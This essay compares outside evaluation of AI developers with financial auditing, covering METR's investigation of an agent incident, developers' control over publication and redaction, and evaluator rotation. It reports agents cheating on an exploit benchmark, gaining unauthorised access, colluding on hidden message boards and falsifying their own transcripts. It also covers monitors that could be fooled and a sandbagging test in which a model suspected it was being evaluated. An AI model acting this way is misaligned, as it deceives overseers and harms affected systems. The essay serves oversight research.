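On 28 July 2026, METR published the questions that it thought outside investigators should answer after an AI agent misbehaves. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reported that these included whether the behaviour could be traced to particular training runs and whether the developer's planned fixes would address the root causes. METR acknowledged that a full investigation could take weeks or months and that a narrower one could establish basic facts sooner. The next day, METR and OpenAI agreed on a narrower investigation.

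METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) lists the seven agreed questions: which models took part, what instructions the agents had, what they did, how they reasoned, whether they tried to conceal their actions, whether they worked together, and whether the nature of the test contributed to the misbehaviour. The test was ExploitGym, in which agents are told to break into software using a specified weakness.

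OpenAI added the question about the test, and the answer was useful. ExploitGym estimates that agents cannot solve about 30 to 40 per cent of the tasks in the intended way, and agents with impossible tasks went looking for ways to cheat. The agreement let the investigators examine how the test had contributed to the incident, but not how the behaviour had arisen in OpenAI's training. One OpenAI researcher told them that the company had trained agents to collaborate in certain cases, which might explain why the agents followed each other's requests, but the investigators weren't allowed to pursue this.

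The agreement also excluded several other subjects:

- whether the incident was part of a wider pattern
- whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances
- how well OpenAI's safeguards worked and how far the security breach went
- the quality of OpenAI's own investigation and its planned repairs

OpenAI set the period as 26 June to 13 July. It said it had chosen the start date because a model first gained administrator access to a shared software store that day, but METR was not allowed to check this. The end date had better support, since Hugging Face also reported cutting off access on 13 July. OpenAI had also said at a security conference that agents had been using unauthorised message boards in training since May and that the compromise of its own systems continued after 13 July, but METR could not examine either.

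The investigators were Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, who was under contract to METR. They were to spend two days at OpenAI at the end of July. OpenAI first gave them about 80 selected transcripts of the agents' actions and reasoning. When they asked for more, it added about 200 transcripts and the full record of the agents' main message board, which arrived late on the last day. In its first draft, METR said it couldn't draw confident conclusions because it didn't know how complete the evidence was.

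On 3 August, METR sent OpenAI a detailed proposal for broader data but said it was willing to continue without that data if it could describe the gaps. OpenAI chose to continue without it because collecting everything would take much longer. It invited the team back on 5 and 6 August to learn more about the existing data.

During that visit, METR checked whether its transcripts were complete, much as an auditor can check a sales ledger by picking delivery notes at random and looking for the matching sales. METR picked 100 messages at random from the message board and searched its transcripts for the agents that had written them. It could trace only three of the 15 messages about the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI repeated the check with about 300 messages and estimated that the transcripts covered roughly 30 per cent of the relevant activity.

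OpenAI then collected a much larger set, about 1,300 transcripts and more than 70,000 messages and files, and invited METR back for a third visit on 15 and 16 August. METR repeated its check and found the likely source of 99 messages out of 100. Parts of many transcripts were missing, so it estimated that it had slightly over 90 per cent of the agents' activity on the board. After the second visit, METR still hadn't known how sophisticated the agents' cooperation was. With the new material, it could reconstruct their large joint projects, and it learned that some agents had falsified entries in their own transcripts. OpenAI deserves credit for the extra visits, but they were by invitation, so the next evaluator can't count on them.

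METR also had no direct access to OpenAI's systems and had to ask for data, though it spoke to nine OpenAI researchers in some depth. It couldn't run the unreleased model behind about 95 per cent of the agents. OpenAI said that it had deactivated the model and that its own researchers couldn't use it either.

The transcripts were also far too long for three people to read, so they had GPT-5.6 Sol agents do most of the analysis, using about $400,000 of free credits from OpenAI. The same model accounted for about 5 per cent of the agents in the attack. An auditor wouldn't let a department under suspicion summarise its own ledgers. METR noticed no lies from the model but couldn't rule them out, and found that the model often adopted the viewpoint of the agent it was reading about. METR also said an investigation like this would have been impossible in the time available without AI help. More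 time, or a capable model from another company, would have reduced the problem.

METR called the investigation an excellent precedent. A commenter on the LessWrong version, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning*, blamed OpenAI for demanding very restrictive terms and then taking credit for an independent investigation. The commenter wanted investigators to have the kind of access that the National Transportation Safety Board gets after a plane crash. Both views are defensible. The investigation produced facts that the public probably wouldn't have had otherwise, but investigators who can't ask how a model was built can't be expected to explain its behavior.

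### Which audit opinion would this have been?

METR answered the seven questions itself and didn't check OpenAI's separate report on the incident. To apply the audit rules, we can treat METR's answers as a set of accounts and suppose that an auditor had only METR's evidence for them.

| Version of the report | Evidence on the agents' actions | Likely opinion |
|---|---|---|
| 1 August, after the first visit | About 285 selected transcripts, coverage unknown | Disclaimer |
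| 7 August, after the second visit | The same transcripts, covering roughly 30% of the relevant activity | Disclaimer |
| 26 August, after the third visit | About 1,300 transcripts, with just over 90% of activity on the message board | Qualified opinion |

Most of the evidence was missing, the gap affected nearly every question, and OpenAI had selected the transcripts. An auditor might accept that collecting the remaining evidence would take time, but still couldn't give an opinion without it.

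The final version is harder to judge. The check on 100 messages is good evidence that the transcripts included nearly all the relevant agents, and the missing tenth is unlikely to change the main sequence of events. The answers about reasoning and concealment are weaker, since METR depended on AI agents to choose and summarise much of the evidence. For some facts about the unreleased model, including whether OpenAI had intended it for production, METR had only OpenAI's word. These gaps are not trivial, but they don't undermine everything. An auditor could write: "In our opinion, the answers fairly describe the agents' conduct, except for the effects of any errors that a fuller examination of their reasoning and of the unreleased model would have revealed."

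Another auditor could reasonably give a disclaimer of opinion, because OpenAI set the days on site and controlled access to the model, and the PCAOB normally expects a disclaimer when a client significantly limits the auditor's work. Whether to give one depends on how far METR's own checks made up for those limits. The checks were better at making up for them in establishing what the agents did than in establishing why.

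If the question had been what caused the incident, an auditor in METR's position would clearly have had to disclaim an opinion, because OpenAI's training was a possible cause and METR couldn't examine it. The ban on piecemeal opinions would then have stopped the auditor from giving opinions on the seven smaller questions, and the public would have lost a lot of useful information. Evaluators shouldn't copy that rule. It makes more sense to treat METR's work as a limited engagement, like an opinion on a balance sheet alone, as long as readers can see what it leaves out.

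METR mostly made the limits of its review clear. The report's title mentions only behaviour, reasoning and collaboration, and the opening summary says that earlier incidents in training and OpenAI's planned repairs were out of scope. OpenAI had also agreed from the start that METR could describe the general scope and terms, a provision worth copying. But METR didn't say until page 21 that it hadn't examined how the behaviour arose in training. An auditor would have to explain such an important limitation right next to the audit opinion.

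## Who controls publication

A warning in an evaluator's report helps readers only if the developer can't remove it. The law ensures that an auditor's opinion on a listed company reaches the public, but it leaves most of the work behind that opinion private. Evaluators have to negotiate whether their conclusions and the work behind them can be published, usually one contract at a time.

### What audit law makes public

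A listed American company must include its auditor's signed report in the annual report it files with the SEC. The auditor writes the report, and PCAOB standards require it to open with the opinion. The auditor has to discuss a draft with the audit committee, and managers normally see one too. They can point out mistakes and argue, but they can't change the text. A company that filed an altered opinion would be deceiving its investors.

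A company also can't easily accept a bad opinion and file anyway, because the SEC's staff ordinarily treats a filing as deficient if the auditor's opinion is adverse, or is qualified because of the accounting or a scope limitation. Most companies facing such an opinion therefore correct the accounts or produce the missing evidence before they file. Much of the auditor's power comes from being able to issue a bad opinion, even when it doesn't have to.

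The public sees very little else of the audit, and the auditor's working papers stay confidential. When the auditor and management have discussed other acceptable ways to account for an important item, Sarbanes-Oxley requires the auditor to tell the audit committee about them and say which treatment it preferred. Investors don't get that information, so they may never learn that the auditor would have chosen a less flattering figure.

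In 2019, the PCAOB began requiring auditors to disclose limited information about these talks, starting with the largest companies. Auditors of most listed companies must now describe "critical audit matters", the important questions raised with the audit committee that were especially hard to judge. The PCAOB doesn't expect auditors to reveal facts the company has kept private, unless they need those facts to explain why a matter was hard or how they dealt with it. Confidentiality is therefore the default in auditing too, but the auditor decides when an explanation requires an exception.

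### The agreement behind the Frontier Risk Report

METR's Frontier Risk Report of May 2026 gave the evaluator more control over publication than its earlier arrangements had. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part. Neal & Leroy (2026), the law firm that advised METR on negotiating the agreements, describes a private report for each company and a public one of more than 300 pages. The work went in this order:

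1. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their raw chains of thought, and confidential information about how it used and monitored them.
2. METR wrote the private reports.
3. Each company decided which of its non-public facts METR could publish.
4. METR wrote the public report and sent the companies a draft a week before the planned publication date.

None of the four developers had a right to approve the public report. METR told them it was sharing the draft to notify them, not to ask permission, and it made only minor edits for accuracy or to add information. This was progress, because some of METR's earlier agreements had required it to submit reports for approval.

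Each company could also withdraw without the public being told, at any point before it approved the release of any of its non-public information. The private reports came before that approval, so a company could apparently read METR's findings and then withdraw. Readers therefore can't tell whether any company besides the four that finished started the process.

Each company could also redact or anonymise any non-public fact about itself. METR mentioned a redaction only if it considered the missing material highly relevant to its conclusions about risk, which it called a subjective judgement. METR stated at the top of the report that the companies had removed nothing important to its conclusions except where noted. It added in a footnote that several interesting details supporting its main claims had been removed without any note in the text. The two statements are consistent, but only METR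 and the companies can judge whether those details were unimportant.

METR also admitted that its need for good working relationships influenced its decisions to leave out some unflattering claims and rarely object to redactions, as well as the design of the exercise, including the offer of a silent exit. One reader commented under METR's Substack post that "the evaluator needs the relationship more than the company needs the evaluation". That seems right for this pilot, since any company could have walked away without losing much.

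METR still published findings unfavourable to the companies. According to its *Progress Report* (2026), AI agents facing hard tasks routinely deceived people or overstepped their limits to finish the task or appear to have finished it. The companies' monitoring systems caught many instances of harmful behaviour but varied in quality, and it was possible to disable or fool them. A METR researcher working inside Anthropic did so with modest effort, although the monitors would have caught him almost at once if they had also covered his notes and brainstorming.

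Most of the criticism, however, was of the industry as a whole, and METR avoided inviting comparisons between companies. Readers learn that monitoring varied in quality but may not learn whose was worst. Financial auditors of four companies would issue a separate, named opinion on each. The pilot's terms suit a report on the state of the industry much better than a verdict on one developer.

### Approval rights before the pilot

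METR published its August 2025 report on GPT-5 under the older arrangement. It tested the model under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI had to approve the report before METR could publish it. When readers on LessWrong asked about the review, METR's Lucas Sato said the cuts were details and exact wording from an "assurance checklist", some longer extracts from the model's reasoning, and some context about an interim report METR had given OpenAI on 1 August. Sato said that none of the cuts had affected METR's conclusions or tone.

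His list was helpful, and a developer can reasonably object to publishing long passages of a model's reasoning. An objection to publishing the checklist is harder to justify, because when an evaluator relies on a company's assurances, their exact wording determines what the company has promised.

In November 2025, OpenAI said in *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* that it reviewed and approved evaluators' publications to protect confidential information and ensure factual accuracy. It also published excerpts from its contracts, which few developers have done. Under one excerpt, an evaluator may use its work for research and academic publication if the use is noncommercial, the evaluator doesn't disclose OpenAI's confidential information without written permission, and OpenAI approves the publication in writing.

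The definitions give OpenAI a lot of control. "Confidential Information" includes the evaluator's own work product, such as the results of tests on an unreleased model, and the terms of the contract itself. The excerpt does not specify the grounds on which OpenAI may refuse approval. It also sets no deadline for replying, so silence has the same effect as a refusal.

Another excerpt is more permissive, exempting information in non-commercial research that comes from a publicly available version of the technology, and most other information after two years, except trade secrets. The two excerpts use different names for the parties, which suggests that they come from different agreements, so a particular evaluator's contract may not contain these exemptions.

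At about the same time, the Future of Life Institute asked developers about publication as part of its safety index. The answers come from the companies and their published documents.

| Developer | When outside evaluators may publish | What the developer writes itself |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | After company review and possible redaction | Its own summary of the key findings |
| OpenAI | Without approval after release, if they test the released model independently; otherwise after review and approval | A summary that the evaluator checks for factual accuracy; final say over system cards |
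| Google DeepMind | Not stated | The reports on the testing, including ratings of how severe the harms are |
| xAI | After company review or possible redaction | Not stated |
| Z.ai | Without approval, after release | Not stated |
| Meta, DeepSeek, Alibaba Cloud | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |

Google DeepMind's arrangement gave outside evaluators the least control over what the public learned. The evaluators chose their own methods and gave the company their analyses and raw data. The company's experts then decided how serious the problems were and wrote them up. A developer with this arrangement doesn't need to redact an evaluator's report, because the evaluator doesn't publish one.

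Z.ai, a Chinese developer, gave the most permissive answer on whether evaluators may publish. But the only evaluator it named is the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, which belongs to a government ministry. Permission to publish doesn't make an evaluator independent or oblige it to publish anything.

### What changed in 2026

In June 2026, a month after METR published the Frontier Risk Report, it still needed OpenAI's communications and legal team to review and approve its report on GPT-5.6 Sol. METR had an informal understanding that the team would check for confidential material and not interfere with its conclusions about safety. METR said it had not changed its conclusions or tone because of the review. But it warned that OpenAI had the legal right to block any conclusion about risk that depended on non-public information, and that the public shouldn't rely on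 such an evaluation as robust formal oversight.

A contract term gave OpenAI the power to block the report. Its restraint rested on an informal understanding, which counts as no more than a habit on the five-grade scale used for safeguards. OpenAI's policy includes factual accuracy among the purposes of the review, while METR mentioned only confidentiality and intellectual property. Checking facts is reasonable, but a developer that dislikes a finding will often think it inaccurate.

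*A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations*, which OpenAI published in spring 2026, recommends that evaluators' reports describe the claim under test, the exact system, the computing budget, and the checks for cheating and other distortions. These are good recommendations, but they don't cover who approved the report or what the developer removed from it.

AVERI's test of Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, one of Google's smaller models, shows that an evaluator can control the test while leaving the result with the developer. AVERI used encrypted questions from a reserve set belonging to MLCommons, an industry group that builds AI benchmarks, and only AVERI could decrypt and grade the answers. According to MINT, AVERI gave Google a confidential report with its observations and some small-scale figures, and nobody published a score.

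AVERI set out to show that the method works, so the missing score isn't evidence that anyone hid a bad result. Still, the public can't tell whether the model did well. This looks easy to fix, because the two parties agree before the test on who will receive the result. They could include the public, or at least a regulator, before anyone knows whether the result is embarrassing.

An Illinois law goes further on paper by requiring frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million to commission independent audits and publish summaries of them from January 2028. Anyone preparing for those audits would benefit from finding out early who writes the summary and whether the auditor can publicly object to it.

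The biggest test of redaction so far came in November with METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR explained that Anthropic could redact any non-public information, but METR could say whether Anthropic had done so and whether any findings depended significantly on what was missing. METR shared its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR included a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss.

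Readers learned much more about the redactions than they did with the Frontier Risk Report, but saw less of the evidence. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish wrote "We redacted a lot" in the statement that ETV Bharat printed. He accepted that this made METR's work harder to check, but said that publishing what was driving the speedup would reveal commercial secrets and show other developers how to go faster.

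Both reasons are plausible, but the redactions still withheld important analysis. METR estimated a twofold speedup, with a range of about 1.3 to 3, and reported no bottleneck that would stop further acceleration. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, pointed out that Anthropic had redacted the analysis of various bottlenecks. Readers who expect a shortage of chips or good ideas to slow the company down soon therefore can't check how METR answered that argument. METR also said that the redactions kept it from giving more detailed estimates, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

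Despite the redactions, METR reported that Anthropic's August report had understated the speedup from AI. Anthropic had said publicly that AI sped up its research significantly, but by less than a factor of two. Privately, its central estimate was just below two, and it thought this was more likely too high than too low, but it also wrote that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that METR calculated a figure of 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

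The public sentence may have been literally true, since 1.97 is less than two. An auditor has to judge whether accounts are fairly stated, and a true but misleading sentence can fail that test. METR applied a similar standard and published its criticism.

Anthropic deserves some credit for not preventing this shortly before it was due to sell shares to the public. But the news that an AI company is improving its models twice as fast as before isn't obviously bad for the share price, so the episode is weaker evidence of what would happen to a finding that threatened the sale.

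### One finding, four routes

Suppose a developer claims that its new model hides mistakes from users in fewer than 1 per cent of long tasks, but an evaluator's tests put the figure at 12 per cent. A comparable accounting problem might involve a company whose customers owe it $500 million. Managers expect 1 per cent of that to go unpaid, but the auditor's evidence suggests 12 per cent. The accounts then overstate what the company will collect by $55 million.

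The auditor raises the $55 million with management and then with the audit committee. If the company corrects the accounts, the public sees only the corrected figure. If the company refuses and the amount is material, the auditor must give a qualified or adverse opinion. The auditor may also drop the finding earlier, either by accepting a weak argument that the customers will pay or by deciding that $55 million is too small to matter. The company could also dismiss the auditor before it signs the opinion, but the company would have to announce the change.

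An evaluator working under the stricter of OpenAI's published terms faces more obstacles. Its figure of 12 per cent is confidential as soon as the evaluator calculates it, because it comes from an unreleased model. The developer can refuse to approve the report, call the figure inaccurate, or not reply, and can mention the problem in milder words in its own system card. Since the contract is confidential too, the evaluator may need permission even to explain why it has published nothing. Its staff may not be able to disclose the finding informally either. METR, for instance, sensibly tells employees to comment on developers only on the basis of public information, which leaves the official report as the only way to disclose a confidential finding.

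In an exercise run under the Frontier Risk Report's terms, the finding would first go into the developer's private report. The developer could then withdraw without the public being told. If it stayed, it could remove the figure or have METR present it without naming the company, and METR would mention the removal only if it judged the figure highly relevant. METR might also choose to leave out the finding to preserve its relationship with the developer. But the developer couldn't rewrite METR's overall conclusion, so a reader might still learn that models at some of the companies often hide their mistakes.

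An evaluator can avoid nearly all of this by testing the model after release. It pays for ordinary access, runs its tests and publishes the 12 per cent without asking anyone's permission. If it previously tested the same model under a confidentiality agreement, it should keep those results separate so it can show that the published ones depend only on public access. The developer could close the evaluator's account or refuse it early access to the next model, but the finding would remain public.

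An evaluator that tests a released model without a partnership, however, may never make the finding. That model may have extra safeguards, its full reasoning may be hidden, and outsiders cannot test the more capable models that the developer uses internally. Any results also come after people have started using the model. METR lists 12 reports on OpenAI's and Anthropic's models, all produced in partnership with the developer. With American developers, then, METR has mostly accepted restrictions on publication in return for more access.

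Once a financial auditor has a material finding, only the auditor can suppress it. An AI evaluator can also suppress its own finding, but the developer usually can too, unless the model is already public.

### Telling redaction from control of the conclusions

Some redactions are clearly justified. METR announced that the October test of OpenAI's internal monitoring had found new vulnerabilities. Publishing exact instructions for exploiting such weaknesses before OpenAI had fixed them would help attackers. Training methods can also be valuable trade secrets, and developers would soon stop giving access to an evaluator that revealed them.

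A developer controls the conclusions when it decides what the evaluator may say the evidence means. It can do this by leaving a conclusion unchanged but removing the fact that would make readers doubt it. Apollo Research's test of GPT-5.5 shows how this can work. Apollo made the model believe that a high score might lead OpenAI to block its release, then checked whether it deliberately did badly. It didn't, which was reassuring. But in 52 per cent of the samples, the model's reasoning showed moderate or stronger signs that it suspected a test of its alignment, compared with none in the comparison cases. A model that suspects a test may behave better than it otherwise would.

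OpenAI discussed both results in its playbook. If it had removed the second on the grounds that the model's reasoning was confidential, the remaining text would still have been true, but it would have reassured readers too much.

An evaluator that has seen the full text of a report can judge its redactions on the public's behalf. METR (2025) found the redactions in Anthropic's pilot risk report justified on balance. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) again covered both the redactions and the report's argument. Financial auditing has no close equivalent, because the published accounts themselves have to be fair.

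Brundage and colleagues would let auditors publish a summary or redacted version of their report while the company's board, its executives and sometimes a regulator receive the whole report. The board could then at least ask managers why they removed evidence from the public version. The proposal would also give companies a structured chance to correct factual errors without unduly influencing the conclusions.

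A reader who has only the public version can look for these signs:

| What to look for | Suggests ordinary redaction | Suggests control of the conclusions |
|---|---|---|
| Reasons | The report names a specific harm for each removal, such as exposing a security weakness | A general appeal to confidentiality, or no reason |
| Effect | The evaluator states whether its conclusions depended on the missing material | No statement, or one that covers only what the evaluator chose to mention |
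| Grounds for review | An agreed list of protected information | Any ground, including "accuracy" or tone |
| Reviewers | Security, technical or legal staff | Communications staff who must approve the whole text |
| Pattern | Favourable and unfavourable details are missing | Only unfavourable details are missing |
| Place of publication | The evaluator publishes its conclusions itself | The conclusions appear only in the developer's summary |

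The pattern of omissions is the hardest sign to check because readers can't see what is missing. They depend on the evaluator to tell them, and an evaluator that wants to keep its access to the models may understate the omissions.

In METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, communications staff took part in the approval, and OpenAI could block conclusions that depended on non-public information. But METR published the report itself, disclosed those terms and said that the review hadn't changed its conclusions. The evidence suggests that OpenAI could have controlled METR's conclusions but didn't. The next agreement could remove most of that power by limiting OpenAI's review to a written list of protected information, and by letting METR publish if OpenAI hasn't identified any in the report within, say, ten working days.

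## How long the same evaluator stays

An evaluator that works with one developer for years learns where the important records are and how the developer's systems behave, so it asks better questions. It also gets used to the developer's explanations and may stop checking things it checked carefully the first time. Audit rules therefore require rotation, which means replacing the auditor after a fixed number of years. Some rules apply only to the partner who leads the audit, while others require replacing the whole firm, which costs more and addresses a different problem.

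### Changing the partner or changing the firm

Gipper, Hail and Leuz (2017), in *On the Economics of Audit Partner Tenure and Rotation*, trace American partner rotation to the 1970s. Until Sarbanes-Oxley, a partner could lead an audit for seven years and return after two years away. Now the lead partner and the reviewing partner, who checks the team's main judgements, must leave after five years and stay away for five. Years in either role count towards the limit, so the two can't avoid it by swapping places. Other partners with a significant part in the audit may stay for seven years and must then leave for two, according to the SEC staff's answers that PwC (2003) reproduces.

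The SEC (2021) exempts audit firms with fewer than five listed clients and fewer than ten partners from its limit on how long a partner can stay on an audit. In return, the PCAOB must review, at least once every three years, each audit on which a partner has stayed past that limit.

American law sets no limit on how long the firm itself may stay, but EU law does. Article 17 of the EU's audit regulation, which Chartered Accountants Ireland's *Auditing and Assurance Standards and Guidance* reproduces, allows a firm ten years. Member states may set a shorter limit, as Accountancy Europe (2022) notes. They may also extend the ten years to 20 if the company puts the audit out to public tender, or to 24 if it appoints a second firm to audit jointly with the first. After an extension, a regulator can exceptionally grant two more years. The firm and the other members of its network in the EU may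 not then audit the company for four years. Merging with another firm doesn't reset the count of years.

Lead partners in the EU must leave a client's audit after seven years and stay off it for three. Their firm must also replace the other senior people on the audit gradually, so that the whole team doesn't leave at once.

Enron shows that it can matter a lot whether a rule limits the lead partner's tenure or the firm's. David Duncan had led Andersen's audit of Enron since 1997, so a five-year limit on partners would not have removed him before the company collapsed at the end of 2001. Andersen had audited Enron since the mid-1980s, so a ten-year limit on firms would have ended the relationship well before the worst of the fraud.

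### Why the US left the firms alone

In August 2011, the PCAOB (2011) asked for comments on limiting how long an audit firm could keep the same client. Over nine years, its inspectors had found audits in which the auditor hadn't been sceptical enough. The board's chairman, James Doty, blamed the "fundamental conflict" of the client paying the auditor. He argued that an auditor that expects to keep a client for decades has a lot to lose by annoying it, and that a fixed end date would reduce the pressure.

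Opponents replied that changing firms is expensive and that new auditors make more mistakes because they don't know the company. Doty admitted to members of Congress that he had little evidence for compulsory firm rotation beyond what his inspectors had seen. In 2013 the House of Representatives voted 321 to 62 for a bill against it, the Journal of Accountancy (2013) reported, though the Senate had not taken up the bill. Companies, audit committees and audit firms also opposed compulsory rotation, according to WilmerHale's *PCAOB Ends Mandatory Rotation Project*. On 5 February 2014, Doty told the SEC that the board was no longer working on it.

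### What happened where auditors had to change

Italy has made companies change audit firms since 1975, so researchers can study the effects directly. Cameran, Marra and Pettinicchio (2015), in *Are there adverse consequences of mandatory auditor rotation*, found that departing firms worked as hard as before but charged 7 per cent more than normal in their final year. New firms charged 16 per cent less than normal in their first year and worked 17 per cent more hours, so they charged about 28 per cent less per hour (0.84 ÷ 1.17 ≈ 0.72). The new firms later raised their fees by more than enough to recover the discount. The quality of reported profits was lower in the first three years after a change than later in the firm's tenure.

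The researchers concluded that Italy's experience doesn't support compulsory firm rotation, but another study of Italy suggests that a fixed end date does some good. Italian auditors served three-year terms, which the client could renew twice. In *Mandatory Audit Firm Rotation and Audit Quality*, Cameran, Prencipe and Trombetta (2016) expected auditors to be strictest in the third term, when they could no longer win reappointment. According to Zanella's *Mandatory Audit Firm Rotation*, they measured strictness by how cautious the accounts were and found more caution in the third term than in either of the first two.

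Both studies found better work late in an audit firm's tenure, but they suggest different causes. Auditors may improve because they have learned the client's business, and rotation would lose that knowledge. They may also improve because the client can no longer reward or punish them, which would mean that the fixed end date protects the public. Both causes probably contribute, but the Italian results can't show how much each does.

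The evidence on replacing only the lead partner is also mixed. Clive Lennox, Xi Wu and Tianyu Zhang published the most favourable result in *Does Mandatory Rotation of Audit Partners Improve Audit Quality?* (2014). They used Chinese records of audit adjustments, which are corrections that auditors get clients to make before the accounts are published. Adjustments were more frequent in a departing partner's last year and in the new partner's first year. The departing partner may have been more careful because a colleague was about to see the files, and the new partner may have noticed errors that the old one had stopped noticing.

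The number of corrections to a company's draft accounts is a more direct measure of an auditor's strictness than most, since researchers elsewhere usually have to guess at strictness from the published accounts. However, more corrections could also mean that the company's drafts had got worse.

Gipper and colleagues found much less in the US. They used confidential PCAOB data on more than 3,300 clients of six large firms from 2008 to 2014, with 3,852 changes of partner. On average, audit quality did not decline over a partner's five years, and there was little sign that new partners brought a fresh look. Audit hours rose in a new partner's first year, so the firms seem to have worked more to make up for the lost knowledge. At large clients, the next partner apparently often shadowed the old one before taking over.

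The same data included 431 changes of audit firm, which caused more disruption. New firms were more likely to report serious weaknesses in a client's financial controls, which suggests that they examined the controls afresh. PCAOB inspectors were also more likely to find fault with the new firms' work, which suggests that the firms didn't yet know their clients well. Companies chose most of these changes themselves, so their own troubles may partly explain both results.

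A smaller American study of 171 mandatory partner rotations between 2003 and 2019 found no benefit from bringing in a new partner, and some evidence of more misstatements just after the change, according to CPA Practice Advisor (2020).

Italy already required companies to change audit firms when it added partner rotation in 2006. A study summarised in Pettinicchio's *Empirical evidence* (2020) found that changing the firm brought no extra benefit after accounting for changes of partner. Changing the partner did seem to improve the accounts, but Pettinicchio warns that this benefit may depend on the firm having to leave eventually.

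These results are fairly weak evidence for forcing developers to change evaluators and better evidence for changing the lead researcher. Gipper and colleagues suggest that lawsuits, inspections and watchful investors may keep American auditors honest however long they stay, and that the five-year limit may be too short for familiarity to do much damage. AI evaluators face little of that outside pressure and have no such limit. The reassuring American averages may therefore not apply to them, and the Chinese result should count for more than it would for an American audit firm.

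### How often the same evaluators return

METR's dated list of risk assessments, which runs to September 2026, labels 19 as partnerships with developers. OpenAI took part in 12 of them and Anthropic in 10. Both totals include the Frontier Risk Report, which also covered Google and Meta, and two reports on models from both OpenAI and Anthropic.

For the other main evaluators, published tests show only the minimum number of times each has worked with a developer. Apollo has tested at least three models for OpenAI (o1, GPT-5 and GPT-5.5) and, in 2025, an early version of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4. In late 2024, the UK's AISI and the American institute that became CAISI jointly tested o1 and an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet before their release.

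| Evaluator | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google | Meta |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR | 12 | 10 | 1 | 1 |
| Apollo Research | At least 3 | At least 1 | Not established | Not established |
| UK AISI | At least 1 | At least 1 | Not established | Not established |
| CAISI | At least 1 | At least 1 | Not established | Not established |

The true totals for Apollo and the two institutes are certainly higher. METR's may be too, since its autumn 2025 progress report mentions capability tests of Claude Opus 4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 that are not listed separately.

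METR has reported on work with both companies in every calendar year since 2023. Under a five-year limit starting in 2023, it would have to stop working with both at the end of 2027. Under the EU's ten-year limit for audit firms, it could continue until the end of 2032.

Years may be the wrong unit for limiting how long an evaluator stays, though. A lead audit partner signs about five annual opinions on a company before rotating off, while METR's list has six entries on OpenAI for 2025 alone. Staff who deal with each other that often can become familiar with one another long before five years have passed.

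There is no known limit on how long an evaluator, or its lead researcher, can keep evaluating the same developer. The central safeguards in Brundage and colleagues' proposal include waiting periods for people who change jobs, but not rotation. Adan and colleagues' summary of AEF-1 has no condition on length of service either. A limit could still exist in AEF-1's full text, in an evaluator's longer conflict-of-interest policy or in a secret contract. It makes sense to grade this safeguard as absent until someone publishes such a limit.

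### A five-year limit with three evaluators

Suppose four developers need outside tests for one kind of danger, such as a model helping someone make biological weapons, and only three evaluators are qualified. Each evaluator may work for several developers but must leave each one after five years and stay away for the next five. All three evaluators start in year 1.

| Evaluators each developer uses at once | Evaluators it may still use in year 6 | Result for years 6–10 |
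|---|---|---|
| One | Two | It switches to one of them and has another in reserve |
| Two | One | It loses its second opinion |
| Three | None | Nobody qualified may test its models |

A developer that uses one evaluator at a time never runs out of evaluators, because the first can return in year 11. If the ban were permanent, it would run out after year 15. A developer that used all three from the start would run out after year 5, so the rule would disadvantage developers that had sought the most scrutiny.

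Even with one evaluator at a time, a developer can run out of eligible evaluators. If one of the three evaluators closes and another has helped to build the developer's safeguards, the developer has only one left, and none after year 5. Capacity is a problem from the first day, because with four developers, at least one evaluator must serve two of them, and a small non-profit may not have the staff. In year 6, all four developers would have to train a new evaluator at the same time, unless the rule staggered the changes.

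An AI evaluator would also lose more useful knowledge than a financial auditor during a five-year absence. An audit partner who comes back after five years finds a company that still has sales, debts and stock. An evaluator that left OpenAI in early 2023 would have last seen GPT-4, and its knowledge of how the company trains and monitors its models would now be nearly useless.

None of these shortages arises if only the lead researcher rotates. An evaluator that evaluates two developers, with a lead for each, can swap the leads after five years and swap them back after ten without hiring anyone. An evaluator with only one developer needs a second qualified lead. Under the American rule, which also rotates an internal reviewer, an evaluator needs four senior people whether it evaluates one developer or two. METR, with 25 technical staff, could probably manage that, but an organisation with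 a single expert in biological weapons could not.

The SEC's exemption for small audit firms suggests that organisation could keep its expert in charge if outsiders reviewed the work at least every three years. AI evaluation has no equivalent of the PCAOB to do these reviews, but another evaluator could do them.

Changing the lead evaluator deals with familiarity, but the new lead still works for an organisation that needs the developer's permission to see its next model. Firm rotation would reduce that dependence near the end of a term, if evaluators behave like Italian auditors in their last three years. But an evaluator that hoped to return after its absence would still have a reason to stay on good terms with the developer. And unless someone else assigned the next evaluator, the developer could comply with the rule while replacing a critic with a friendlier evaluator every five years.

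### Other ways to get a fresh look

The most thorough substitute is to have two evaluators answer the same question separately. EU law already lets an audit firm stay longer if the company appoints a second auditor. A second firm can find serious problems, as KPMG did at Wirecard. EY had audited the company for about a decade when its supervisory board hired KPMG to investigate allegations of fraud. In April 2020 KPMG reported that it couldn't confirm whether much of the company's revenue existed, and Wirecard collapsed two months later.

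For this to work in AI, each evaluator should choose its own tests and write down its conclusions before seeing the other's. The UK and US institutes' joint tests and METR's work with Redwood Research brought in people from another organisation, but people who share evidence and write one report can make the same mistakes. Two separate evaluations also need twice as many experts, who are scarce, and more of the developer's time. They make most sense for high-stakes conclusions, such as that a model can't help a novice make a biological weapon.

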